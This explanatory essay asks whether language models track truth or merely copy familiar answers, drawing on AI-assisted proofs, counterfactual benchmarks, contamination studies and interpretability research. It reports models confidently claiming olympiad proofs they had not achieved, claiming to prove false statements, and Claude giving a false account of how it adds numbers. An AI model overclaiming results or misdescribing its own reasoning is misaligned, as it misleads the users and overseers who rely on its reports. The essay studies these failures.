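In most of these cases, people had no answer rather than a wrong one. Mathematicians had long assumed the Riemann hypothesis was true. The copier would have correctly said so too, but it couldn't have produced the proof. A better example of a model contradicting its sources would be the exponential time hypothesis, which puts a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Experts had long assumed it was true, and in October OpenAI said its model had disproved it. If the disproof is correct, the model was right where nearly everyone who wrote on the subject was wrong. Experts were still working through the disproof when Hindustan Times reported the claim.

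### Who deserves the credit?

The Riemann proof involved a mathematician, a model, a proof checker, the training that rewarded the model, and the many people whose mathematics the model learned. Most of them deserve some credit, but for different things.

We can trust the proof because Lean checked it, but Lean didn't find it. If a proof is 1,000 characters long and there are 50 possible characters, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of that length. Someone who fed random strings to Lean would almost certainly never find the proof, so whatever wrote it must have been far better than chance at producing valid steps.

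The model needn't have been reliable, however. If it writes a correct proof in one attempt out of 100, and we let it make 500 attempts and keep whatever passes the check, we have about a 99 per cent chance of getting a correct proof. The model and the check together are then reliable, even though the model alone isn't. A model may also use Lean while it works, as models can in Epoch's test. A mathematician might likewise use a computer to check her algebra, and we usually still give her credit, especially if she can tell from the error message what to fix.

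The model's failures matter too. OpenAI published results on about 9 per cent of the problems it had set. If the model reported that it couldn't solve the others, it was fairly good at recognising a valid proof. If it produced thousands of confident but invalid proofs that people or programs rejected, much of the sensitivity to validity came from those people or programs. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, but the failed attempts would be even more useful.

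Rewards for checked answers may explain how a model got its ability, but the model still deserves credit for using it, as a pupil does for using what a teacher taught. An ordinary reward for a correct answer also contains no information about how to prove a theorem that nobody has proved. Human writers supplied the definitions, the known theorems and many of the methods, but mathematicians had all of these too and hadn't found the proofs.

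The people who used the models contributed different amounts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Levent Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a comparable result in an easier setting. One step of Stepanov's proof doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits he isn't yet an expert in Claude's part of the argument. This looks like the kind of joint credit Greco describes, at least if a model can be a partner.

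In contrast, nearly all of OpenAI's October results came from one AI agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. People therefore had less room to steer the model, but a prompt can contain a useful hint, and OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

Prizes don't settle who deserves epistemic credit. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and had not decided in early December whether to give it to Alpöge. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era". The institute could decide who should get the money without deciding whether Claude was competent.

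### Do new proofs only recombine old ones?

A model's proofs are, in one sense, new arrangements of human ideas. Every step of a Lean proof follows by fixed rules from axioms and earlier results, and the Riemann proof builds directly on Mathlib, a library of mathematics that people developed. But the same is true of any proof that a person writes in Lean, and mathematicians would hardly ever deserve credit if recombining old material didn't count.

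Nearly all recombinations of old mathematics are worthless. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew contained an error that started with a single wrong sign. A proof with one wrong sign looks almost exactly like a valid proof and may be just as typical of mathematical writing. Regularly producing valid proofs therefore requires the model, the checker or both to respond to validity, not just to what proofs usually look like.

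A more interesting version of the objection is that models succeed only where people have already done most of the work. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) reports that Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, called the Riemann proof largely a victory of human mathematics because it rests on structures that people built. She thinks mathematics has always been about building and understanding such structures, and that proving results is only part of it.

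This may well be a good reason to call the models' work less original than Riemann's or Balaban's. It is a weaker reason to deny that the models are sensitive to validity, since finishing another person's proof still requires getting every remaining step right.

It is also hard to say how original the Riemann proof is. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. Mathematicians need to understand the proof better before they can tell which of these it contains, if either. The other half of the Yang–Mills problem, known as the mass gap, may be a clearer test. Witten thinks there is no comparable work there for a model to build on, and he guesses that a solution is far off. If a model solved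 it soon, it would be much harder to argue that models only finish what people have nearly done.

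## Do correct answers survive when familiarity and correctness come apart?

On most questions the familiar answer is also correct, so the copier and the tracker give the same reply. To tell them apart, we need questions on which the familiar answer is wrong. Arithmetic in an unusual base provides many of these. Base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8, and a 1 in the second column stands for nine. The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9, because 7 + 2 makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1, and 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again. A system that only repeated the sums people usually write would answer 89. Sums like 12 + 34 don't separate the two, because the answer is 46 in both bases and the copier would get it right.

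In a fair test, the altered question should be about as hard as the ordinary one, because otherwise a lower score might only reflect the extra difficulty. We also have to check that the model has interpreted the alteration correctly, since a model that missed the words "in base 9" would give the base-10 answer, 89, even if it could add in any base.

### Adding in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 tasks on this plan. They write the correct answer as f_w(x), where f is the task (such as addition), x is the question and w is the set of conditions (such as the base). Ordinary tests give a model new values of x, but Wu and colleagues changed w while keeping the method of reasoning the same. They tested four models from early 2023, including GPT-4, on 1,000 two-digit addition problems in each of five bases.

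| Base | GPT-4, answering directly | GPT-4, told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% |

To check that GPT-4 understood the bases, the researchers asked it which number comes after a given number. It was right 90 per cent of the time in base 9, so misunderstanding explains only a small part of the drop. Difficulty doesn't explain the drop well either, because GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in base 9, which is closer to base 10.

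Accuracy also dropped on the other tasks. GPT-4 correctly predicted what 73.5 per cent of a set of Python programs would do, but only 24.8 per cent when the researchers told it to number list items from 1 instead of 0. It judged 98.8 per cent of a set of arguments correctly, but 82.7 per cent after the researchers rewrote the premises to defy common sense. The standard in that task is validity, so the truth of the premises should have made no difference.

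GPT-4 can't have relied only on memorized answers, even in base 10. It got 83.4 per cent of four-digit sums right, and there are 81 million ways to pair two four-digit numbers, very few of which anyone has written down. It must have had some procedure for adding, but one that worked much better in base 10 than in base 9. Wu and colleagues similarly conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. Models that did better on the ordinary tasks usually did better on the altered ones too, which suggests that some of the skill carried over.

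### Ciphers with probable and improbable answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) kept the rule the same and varied how probable the correct answer was as text. They expected a system trained to predict the next word to do better when the correct answer was a likely string of words, even if a fixed rule determined it. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13 per cent when it was an improbable one. It reversed lists of words correctly 97 per cent of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53 per cent when it was not.

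The mistakes could be fluent. One cipher shifts each letter 12 places along the alphabet. When GPT-4 was given the encoded form of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It decoded the same message correctly when the shift was 13 places, which is over 100 times more common online. It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. But when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

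When GPT-4 decoded a probable message correctly, it succeeded partly because the message was probable. Favouring likely sentences isn't always a fault. Someone reading a smudged postcard sensibly assumes that the illegible word after "lovely" is "weather", and a model that decodes letters unreliably will get more messages right if it leans towards sentences that people might write. But these ciphers were fully legible, so a model that decoded each letter reliably would not have needed that help.

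In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, the same group (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable messages to 92 per cent for the most probable. But the gap between common and rare versions of a task had almost closed. For example, o1 scored 100 per cent at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9 per cent from the second letters.

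The gap between common and rare tasks reappeared on harder questions. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at putting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse order. It also produced far more hidden reasoning when forming acronyms from words' second letters than when forming ordinary ones. McCoy and colleagues infer from this that o1 still found the rare task harder. That seems right, but it hardly counts against o1's competence. A person would also need longer to pick out the second letters, and would deserve at least as much credit for getting them right.

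### Altered puzzles, tables and histories

In a well-known puzzle, a farmer needs seven crossings to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. If he has only the goat, he needs one crossing, but a copier might still say seven. The altered puzzle is much easier than the original, so difficulty can't explain a wrong answer here, though it might in base 9.

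*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants with different answers. The best models solved nearly all the originals but did much worse on the variants, mostly because they recited the stock solution or overcomplicated the problem. Prompting the models to think in a structured way improved their results on the variants, but they still did worse than on the originals.

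*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used similar "unpuzzles". The people writing them were instructed to make a small edit that trivialised a famous puzzle, and to check that large models still gave the old answer. This is a good way to find failures but a poor way to estimate how common they are. If a writer tries ten edits and keeps only the two that a model gets wrong, the model will fail on the whole collection despite having got the other eight right. A wrong answer may also come from a charitable reading of the puzzle, just as someone who hears about a farmer, a goat and a river might reasonably assume that the speaker forgot to mention the wolf.

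Researchers can prevent this misreading by putting the altered facts in a table and asking what follows from the table. An answer is then correct if the table supports it. In *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini did as well with altered facts as with true ones when it only had to read a single cell. On the hardest questions, which required longer reasoning, its accuracy fell from 77.03 per cent with true facts to 58.11 per cent with altered ones. This may be because the model reads the table correctly but reverts to memorised facts partway through its reasoning. The gap was smaller for stronger models but did not disappear.

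The largest models show signs of the same weakness. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked six of them to work out at length what would follow from an imaginary change to the world, and measured "premise drift", or straying from the supposition. For example, a model asked about an Earth with no Moon would drift if it described the Moon's tides. The rate was 14.5 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 35.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Gaps in the causal explanation were more common, at 49.3 and 70.3 per cent respectively, but they are weaker evidence about familiarity, because an essay about real history can also skip a step.

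Newer models have therefore closed some of the gaps, such as those on single altered facts and on easy but unusual versions of a task. The later experiments use different tasks from Wu and colleagues', so they don't directly show how a current model would do in base 9. The failures that remain in 2026 seem to occur mostly when a model has to keep applying an unusual assumption over many steps.

### When the test has leaked

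A high score may also mean that the model saw the questions in training, which researchers call contamination. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites a comparison between GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems, and a new set made to match it, on which some models did up to 8 per cent worse. It also cites a finding that reordering the options in MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, lowered accuracy by up to 13 per cent. That drop might be due to memorised answers or just to a preference for certain positions.

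Contamination can make the gap between familiar and altered questions look larger or smaller than it should. Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of a certain kind of problem. If it has memorised 30 of the 100 questions on a test and solves 60 per cent of the other 70, it will score 72 on the test and 60 on an altered version. That 12-point gap comes entirely from memory. If someone then publishes the altered version, and a later model with the same ability memorises 30 questions from each version, it will score 72 on both and the gap will disappear.

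Wu and colleagues published their data, and they acknowledge that unusual conditions such as rotated drawings may already have been in the training text. A later model's good score on their tasks would therefore be hard to interpret. Newly written questions avoid much of this difficulty because nobody has posted their answers, although they can still resemble published questions.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

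A definition can also be familiar when the correct answers about how it applies to new cases are not. Many textbooks define a sonnet, but nobody has yet said whether a poem written this morning is one.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that exams ask only a few of the possible questions about a concept. Because people misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways, we can choose a small set of questions, called a keystone, such that any person who answers them all correctly would also apply the concept correctly everywhere else. A model might misunderstand the concept in ways that no person does, so it could pass the keystone and still go wrong elsewhere. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

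"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports that seven models correctly defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology 94.2 per cent of the time. They often failed to apply the concepts they had defined. GPT-4o, for example, clearly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, recognised that it didn't. The paper measures such failures with a "potemkin rate", which was 0.55 for recognising examples of a correctly defined concept, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing them.

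The figure of 0.55 is double the models' error rate, which was about 27 per cent. A model that guesses whether something is an example will be right half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make guessing score 1. The models did far worse at this task than at giving definitions, but far better than chance.

In a second test, the models wrote new questions, answered them and graded their own answers. Their grading went against the expected verdict about 31 per cent of the time, which is reported, again doubled, as a rate of 0.62. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also fail to notice its mistakes. But a single slip in grading also counts as misunderstanding. In their example, Claude correctly answered that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but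 did not accept this answer when grading it.

The researchers also measured incoherence, meaning how often a model disagreed with its own earlier examples of a concept. OpenAI's o3-mini did much better than GPT-4o on incoherence (0.03 against 0.64, where lower is better) but worse on the self-grading test (0.66 against 0.46, where lower is also better). If both measured how well a model understands concepts, we would expect the same model to do better on both.

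The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks. Many students can recite the quadratic formula and then misuse it, so a correct definition alone is weak evidence of understanding even in people. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate this objection and tried requiring some correct applications as well, which improved the results only modestly. But they then counted a concept as understood only if the model got ten further questions right. A model that was right 90 per cent of the time would manage this in only about 35 per cent of cases, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. They answer the worry that the tasks were too hard with examples of mistakes that no competent person would make, but giving the same test to a group of people would have provided better evidence.

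Even so, the difference between defining and applying is roughly what we would expect if a model's definitions came partly from memory. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may well be lower now.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The nearest thing to outcome luck in these experiments is a correct answer that a model reaches by bad reasoning. A problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) shows how this can happen. It asks for which positive whole numbers k the following is a whole number for every positive whole number n:

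[C(n, 0)ᵏ + C(n, 1)ᵏ + … + C(n, n)ᵏ] / (n + 1)

The answer is every even k. Odd values are easy to rule out, because when n = 2 the expression is (2 + 2ᵏ)/3, which is a whole number only if k is even. Proving that every even k works for every n is much harder. Someone who tries k = 2 and k = 4 with a few small values of n and answers "all even numbers" gets the right answer without a proof.

The same habit would lead them to conclude that n² + n + 41 is always prime. It is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it is 1,681, or 41 × 41. Checking small cases provides some evidence, so the answer to the olympiad problem isn't pure luck. But the reasoning doesn't meet the standard of validity, and the same method could easily have produced a false answer to a similar problem.

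In *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), four experienced judges graded the proofs that 11 models wrote for the six USAMO problems, starting within hours of the problems' release. The best model averaged 30 per cent (12.6 points out of 42), and seven scored below 5 per cent. The models nearly always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't.

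Models of that time rivalled top human competitors in contests that mark only the final answer. The olympiad problems are considerably harder than the problems in those contests, so the comparison doesn't establish that the models' good results there were mostly bluff. To find out how many correct final answers came from faulty reasoning, someone would have to grade the working behind them.

The low scores lasted about a year. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 98 per cent on the 2026 olympiad. A panel of language models graded the proofs, and people then reviewed every solution. The human review matters because two of the three models that Petrov and colleagues tried as judges in 2025 greatly overrated the proofs, by a factor of up to 22. The reviewed score is strong evidence that GPT-5.5 can write valid proofs, and it fits with the research results that models produced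 later in the year.

However, when an olympiad problem says "prove that", a proof exists. To separate what is usual from what is correct, we have to ask for a proof of something false. *Beyond Benchmarks* includes such a test, based on recent research papers, and reports that models frequently claim to prove the false statements. They are apparently much better at finding a proof than at noticing that none exists. Their training may partly explain this, if they were rewarded mostly on problems that had solutions. Until this improves, a model's claim to have proved something is weak evidence that it has, so we have to check the proof.

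### Does confidence follow the evidence?

A tracker should become more confident in a claim when it gets evidence for it, and less confident when it gets evidence against it. P(H) is the tracker's confidence in a claim H, and P(H | E) is its confidence in H once it has evidence E. E supports H if P(H | E) is greater than P(H), counts against H if it is smaller, and is irrelevant to H if the two are equal.

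*From Evidence to Belief* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o against these conditions by giving them different kinds of text along with a question. These are GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions.

| Text supplied with the question | Correct answers | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 92.5% |
| Good evidence | 91.5% | 98.6% |
| The same evidence, altered to conflict with the truth | 67.5% | 87.5% |
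| The right answer, from a guess or a vague memory | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| Evidence about a different question | 70.0% | 86.1% |

In the row about guesses, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 15 points, so it often adopted the guesser's answer, but its stated confidence fell slightly. It may have treated the source as poor and still rated the suggestion above its own answer. This worked well in the experiment because every such guess was right. To test whether the model can tell a lucky guess from a good reason, we would also have to give it wrong guesses.

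GPT-3.5 behaved worse on school maths problems, where its confidence rose from 74.0 to 93.1 per cent when it saw misleading working, while its accuracy fell from 7.8 to 2.3 per cent. Following misleading evidence can be reasonable, as with the forged act of parliament, but it is less so here because a solver can check the arithmetic. Both models are now old, so the experiment is more useful as a design for future tests than as evidence about present systems.

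Models also express confidence through their choice of words. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, compared 75 essays by experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by recent models. The models' essays had more rhetorical devices, such as lists of three, relative to the number of phrases that indicate a claim's basis, such as "some studies suggest", than either group of human essays. The models also used about twice as many empty expressions of hesitation, such as remarks about how complex an issue is.

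This measure doesn't involve checking the evidence for any claim, so a well-supported statement in florid prose still counts against its author. Bakhshi's prompt also told the models to take a clear position and engage honestly with uncertainty, which may have encouraged both the emphasis and the hesitation. The study gives readers a reason not to judge a model's grounds by its tone, but it doesn't show how good those grounds were.

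### Competence and performance

Defenders of the models can reply that failures like these show limits of performance, not a lack of competence. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction for people, who know the grammar of their language but still stumble over long sentences. Most adults who understand base 9 would add slowly in it and make mistakes. Wu and colleagues accept that people might do worse under unfamiliar conditions when short of time, but expect them to do well given enough time to think and revise. They did not test this hypothesis on people.

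Their own data give the reply some support. When they showed GPT-4 sixteen worked examples before each sum, its score in base 9 rose from 38.6 to 88.4 per cent. Sixteen examples can't contain the answers to 1,000 sums, so GPT-4 must already have had most of what it needed. But its score was still below the 99.9 per cent it got in base 10.

Programming provides a stronger test. Sharma and Chopra gave models 80 short problems to solve in deliberately awkward programming languages. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and a program in Shakespeare looks like the script of a play. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python, but no model solved more than about 11 per cent in any of the awkward languages, even with the documentation in the prompt. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, then let models run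 and revise their programs any number of times. Together, the two experiments show how much GPT-5.4's score on Brainfuck depended on the test conditions.

| What GPT-5.4 could do | Problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Read the documentation and write one program | 2 |
| Revise the program up to five times after seeing the errors | 5 |
| Run programs freely, but write all the Brainfuck itself | 29 |
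| Run programs freely, and write Python programs that produce the Brainfuck | 79 |

GPT-5.4 could solve these problems in Brainfuck, despite its result in the first row. It got its best score by working mostly in Python, which it knew well, but a Python program that writes correct Brainfuck still depends on getting right what each Brainfuck command does. Similarly, if an accountant added Roman numerals by converting them to ordinary digits and converting the sum back, we would still say that she got the answer through her own competence, because she had to know how the two notations correspond.

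The models also changed their methods when their programs failed to meet the standard, which was to give the required output. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand, and it failed the tests. Without anyone suggesting it, the model then wrote a Python program that generated a 24,500-character Brainfuck program, which passed all six tests.

Better conditions made little difference for Claude Haiku 4.5. It solved 4 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, 3 when given written advice based on the stronger models' methods, and 7 when given a library of ready-made tools. The advice alone made no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the same library raised its score from 12 to 64. It is hard to maintain that Haiku had the competence and only the conditions were bad. Sonnet's case is less clear, because the library may have supplied part of the competence.

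If defenders of the models blame every failure on performance rather than competence, no result could count against their view. They should agree in advance on what help is fair, such as plenty of time, a few examples and a check that the model has understood the rule. If a model still fails with that help, and its wrong answers are mostly the familiar ones, they should concede that it lacks the competence. The kind of mistake matters because a model that is adding in base 9 and slips might say that 27 + 62 is 90 or 101, when the correct answer is 100. If it keeps answering 89, it is probably giving the base-10 answer.

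Critics have to accept a similar risk. If a model does as well on altered questions as on ordinary ones, they can suggest that the altered versions were in its training text. But they should give up this explanation when the questions are new and the model's few mistakes don't favour the familiar answer. The explanation already looks weak for GPT-5.4's results in Shakespeare, a programming language for which Sharma and Chopra found only 11 tagged projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared with 684,596 for Python. With tools, the model solved all 80 Shakespeare problems.

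## What inside a model produces its correct answers?

Suppose two programs both answer "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The first has stored this question with its answer. The second has stored the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, and combines them. If Texas moved its capital to Houston and someone corrected the entry for Texas, the second program would give the new answer for Dallas, El Paso and every other Texan city. The first would keep answering "Austin" until someone corrected each stored answer.

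Both programs are right today, but only the second reaches its answer through the facts that make it correct, so it has a better claim to epistemic credit. A tester can try to tell such systems apart by altering the questions, but can ask only so many and may not know which ones a system has already seen. We can also look inside the network. If we can find where it represents Texas, we can change that representation and see whether the answer changes to match.

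### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A network's individual units are hard to interpret because each serves many unrelated functions, so the researchers built a second network that approximates the first using 30 million "features". Each feature is active on only a few inputs and often corresponds to something recognisable, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features strengthened or weakened which others, then tested the resulting diagram by altering the matching activity in the original model.

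When researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it gave words that weren't capitals. Finally, they replaced the Texas activity with California activity taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

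The researchers also found signs of a shortcut that skipped Texas. The model therefore combined the two imaginary programs, but the swap shows that the two-step route was strong enough to determine the answer. Because the answer changed to fit the model's premises, this is evidence of sensitivity to validity, but not evidence that the premises came from a good source. If most of the training text had put Dallas in Oklahoma, the same route would presumably have led to Oklahoma City.

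A medical example is closer to weighing evidence. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her upper abdomen, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. The model suggested disturbed vision. The symptoms had activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested loss of appetite instead, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts. In another case, the model sensibly suggested asking about chest pain, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis.

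We can't tell from these examples how often models produce correct answers this way. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from the successes. The second network also only approximates the original model, so the changes they made to the original are the more convincing evidence.

### Adding 36 and 59

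Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimates that the total is near 92. The other works out the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95.

Choosing the number nearest the estimate that has the right last digit gives the true sum whenever the estimate is less than 5 off, because numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. Here the estimate is 92, which is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85. If the estimate had been 88, the nearest candidate would have been 85. We would therefore expect a model that adds this way to be wrong by exactly ten sometimes, which a tester could look for.

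The model also uses the same table outside written sums. The table's feature for "6 plus 9" was active when the model was completing a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 gives 1995, the correct year of publication. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998. This is hard to explain if the model had only stored common sums, because nothing in the reference looks like a sum.

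When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the researchers found a different method inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, and learned to add in a different way. If so, the model got the sum right because it could add, but its explanation was an imitative falsehood, a false statement that repeats what people usually say.

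The model still deserves credit for the sum, even though its explanation is false. Pritchard's chicken-sexer can't say how she tells the chicks apart either, and many philosophers still credit her with knowledge. But the false explanation does mean that we can't find out whether a model reasoned well just by asking it.

### Recognising a name

Whether a model deserves credit for its answers can also depend on what makes it answer or decline. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and replied that it had no definite record of him. They found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the model something. For Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed this group, and the model answered "basketball". When the researchers switched on the known-answer features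 for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in two of Google's Gemma models and one of Meta's Llama models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. One feature was active for the film *12 Angry Men*, and another was active for the invented title "20 Angry Men" and for "Michael Joordan".

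Changing these features changed what the models did. When the researchers strengthened the feature for unknown names in the smaller Gemma model, it refused to answer almost every question, including one about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the feature for known names, it invented facts about a player who doesn't exist. The unknown-name feature works partly by weakening the link between the name and later parts of the network that retrieve facts about it. The features came from the base model, before it was fine-tuned to admit ignorance, so the fine-tuning seems to have repurposed an existing mechanism.

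This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't have the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. Several known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, and they inhibited the refusal. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The model had declined without this intervention when asked about Joshua Batson, one of the study's authors, whose name it didn't recognise.

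If Karpathy had been an author of that paper, the model would have been right by outcome luck, and readers could not have told this from its reply. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests reward guessing, which explains why developers might end up with models that guess. The Karpathy case shows one way a model comes to guess instead of refusing.

However, the known mechanism is only a partial explanation. Strengthening the features for unknown names didn't make Claude refuse to answer the question about Michael Jordan, and the researchers generally had to change the features a great deal to get interesting effects.

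### Reading truth from a network's activity

These studies trace how particular answers come about. Other researchers have asked a more general question, which is whether models represent the difference between true and false statements at all. Their main tool is a probe, a simple classifier that they train on a network's internal activity. As a model reads a sentence, its state at a given layer is a long list of numbers, x. A linear probe computes

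p(x) = σ(θ · x)

where θ is a list of weights, θ · x multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and σ turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers choose θ so that true statements get high scores and false ones get low scores. If this works for statements that the probe hasn't seen, some information about truth must be present in the activity, or at least information about something that goes with truth.

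Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, calculated θ by subtracting the average activity for false statements from the average for true ones. They used Meta's LLaMA-2 models and plain statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", correctly classified over 95 per cent of statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true or false. The two sets of statements have little in common except that each contains both true and false ones.

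They also added θ to the model's activity while it judged statements, to see if the model would then treat false statements as true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it called true statements true. In the middle-sized model, adding a direction found from statements about cities scored 0.85 on statements about Spanish words. Subtracting that direction while the model judged true statements scored 0.97 for the opposite effect, making the model treat them as false.

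Marks and Tegmark used negated statements to test whether the direction only separates likely text from unlikely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the statement false. Probes trained to recognise likely text did worse than chance on some sets of negated statements, so the models must represent something more relevant to truth than likelihood.

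Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, object more generally that a probe may detect something that often goes with truth, such as whether a statement is commonly believed, appears in textbooks or is easy to check online. They compare it to a program that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which all the cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand, and so may learn to recognise grass. They tested some earlier probes that got about 83 per cent of scientific statements right, but only about 41 per cent of the negated versions. Accuracy on the negated versions reached only 53 per cent after training that included the original statements and some negated statements about companies.

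Later work has mostly answered the point about negation. Marks and Tegmark found that probes did better on negated statements if their training included some, and later researchers found that new probes trained on negated statements were about as accurate as ordinary ones. But the general objection still stands and matters a great deal for the copier and the tracker.

| Statement | True? | Widely believed? | Likely wording? |
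|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The city of Paris is not in Poland | Yes | Yes | No |
| The city of Paris is not in France | No | No | Yes |
| Cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis | No | Yes | Yes |

The two middle rows separate truth from likely wording, but only the last row separates truth from popular belief. Marks and Tegmark used uncontroversial statements and acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from common belief. We would expect a sophisticated copier to contain a direction for popular belief.

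Some researchers have tried to avoid this difficulty by training probes without labels. They look for a direction on which a statement's score and the score of its negation add up to 1, as the probabilities of truth and falsehood should. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that many other properties pass this test. Let P(x) mean that x is commonly believed. Then

Pr(x ∧ P(x)) + Pr(¬x ∨ ¬P(x)) = 1

because the second statement is simply the negation of the first. A probe for "true and commonly believed" is therefore as coherent as a probe for "true".

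Popular misconceptions are a better test because the popular answer is often false. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained and tested probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about such misconceptions. They measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The probes scored at least 0.75 on the original questions, so the activity reflects more than what most people believe. But the true answers in TruthfulQA often correct a false assumption, and a probe could learn to recognise the tone of a correction. The evidence would be more convincing if a probe trained on uncontroversial facts about cities could also recognise misconceptions about health.

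In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show one way that training on next-word prediction could produce a direction for truth. They trained a tiny network on text in which true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false with false. The network first memorised individual facts, then learned to separate true statements from false ones, which helped it predict what would come next. A text that says the Moon landings were faked, for example, is more likely than most to make another false claim. However, errors that careful writers share would occur among true statements, so this kind of training would not reward the network for separating those errors from truths.

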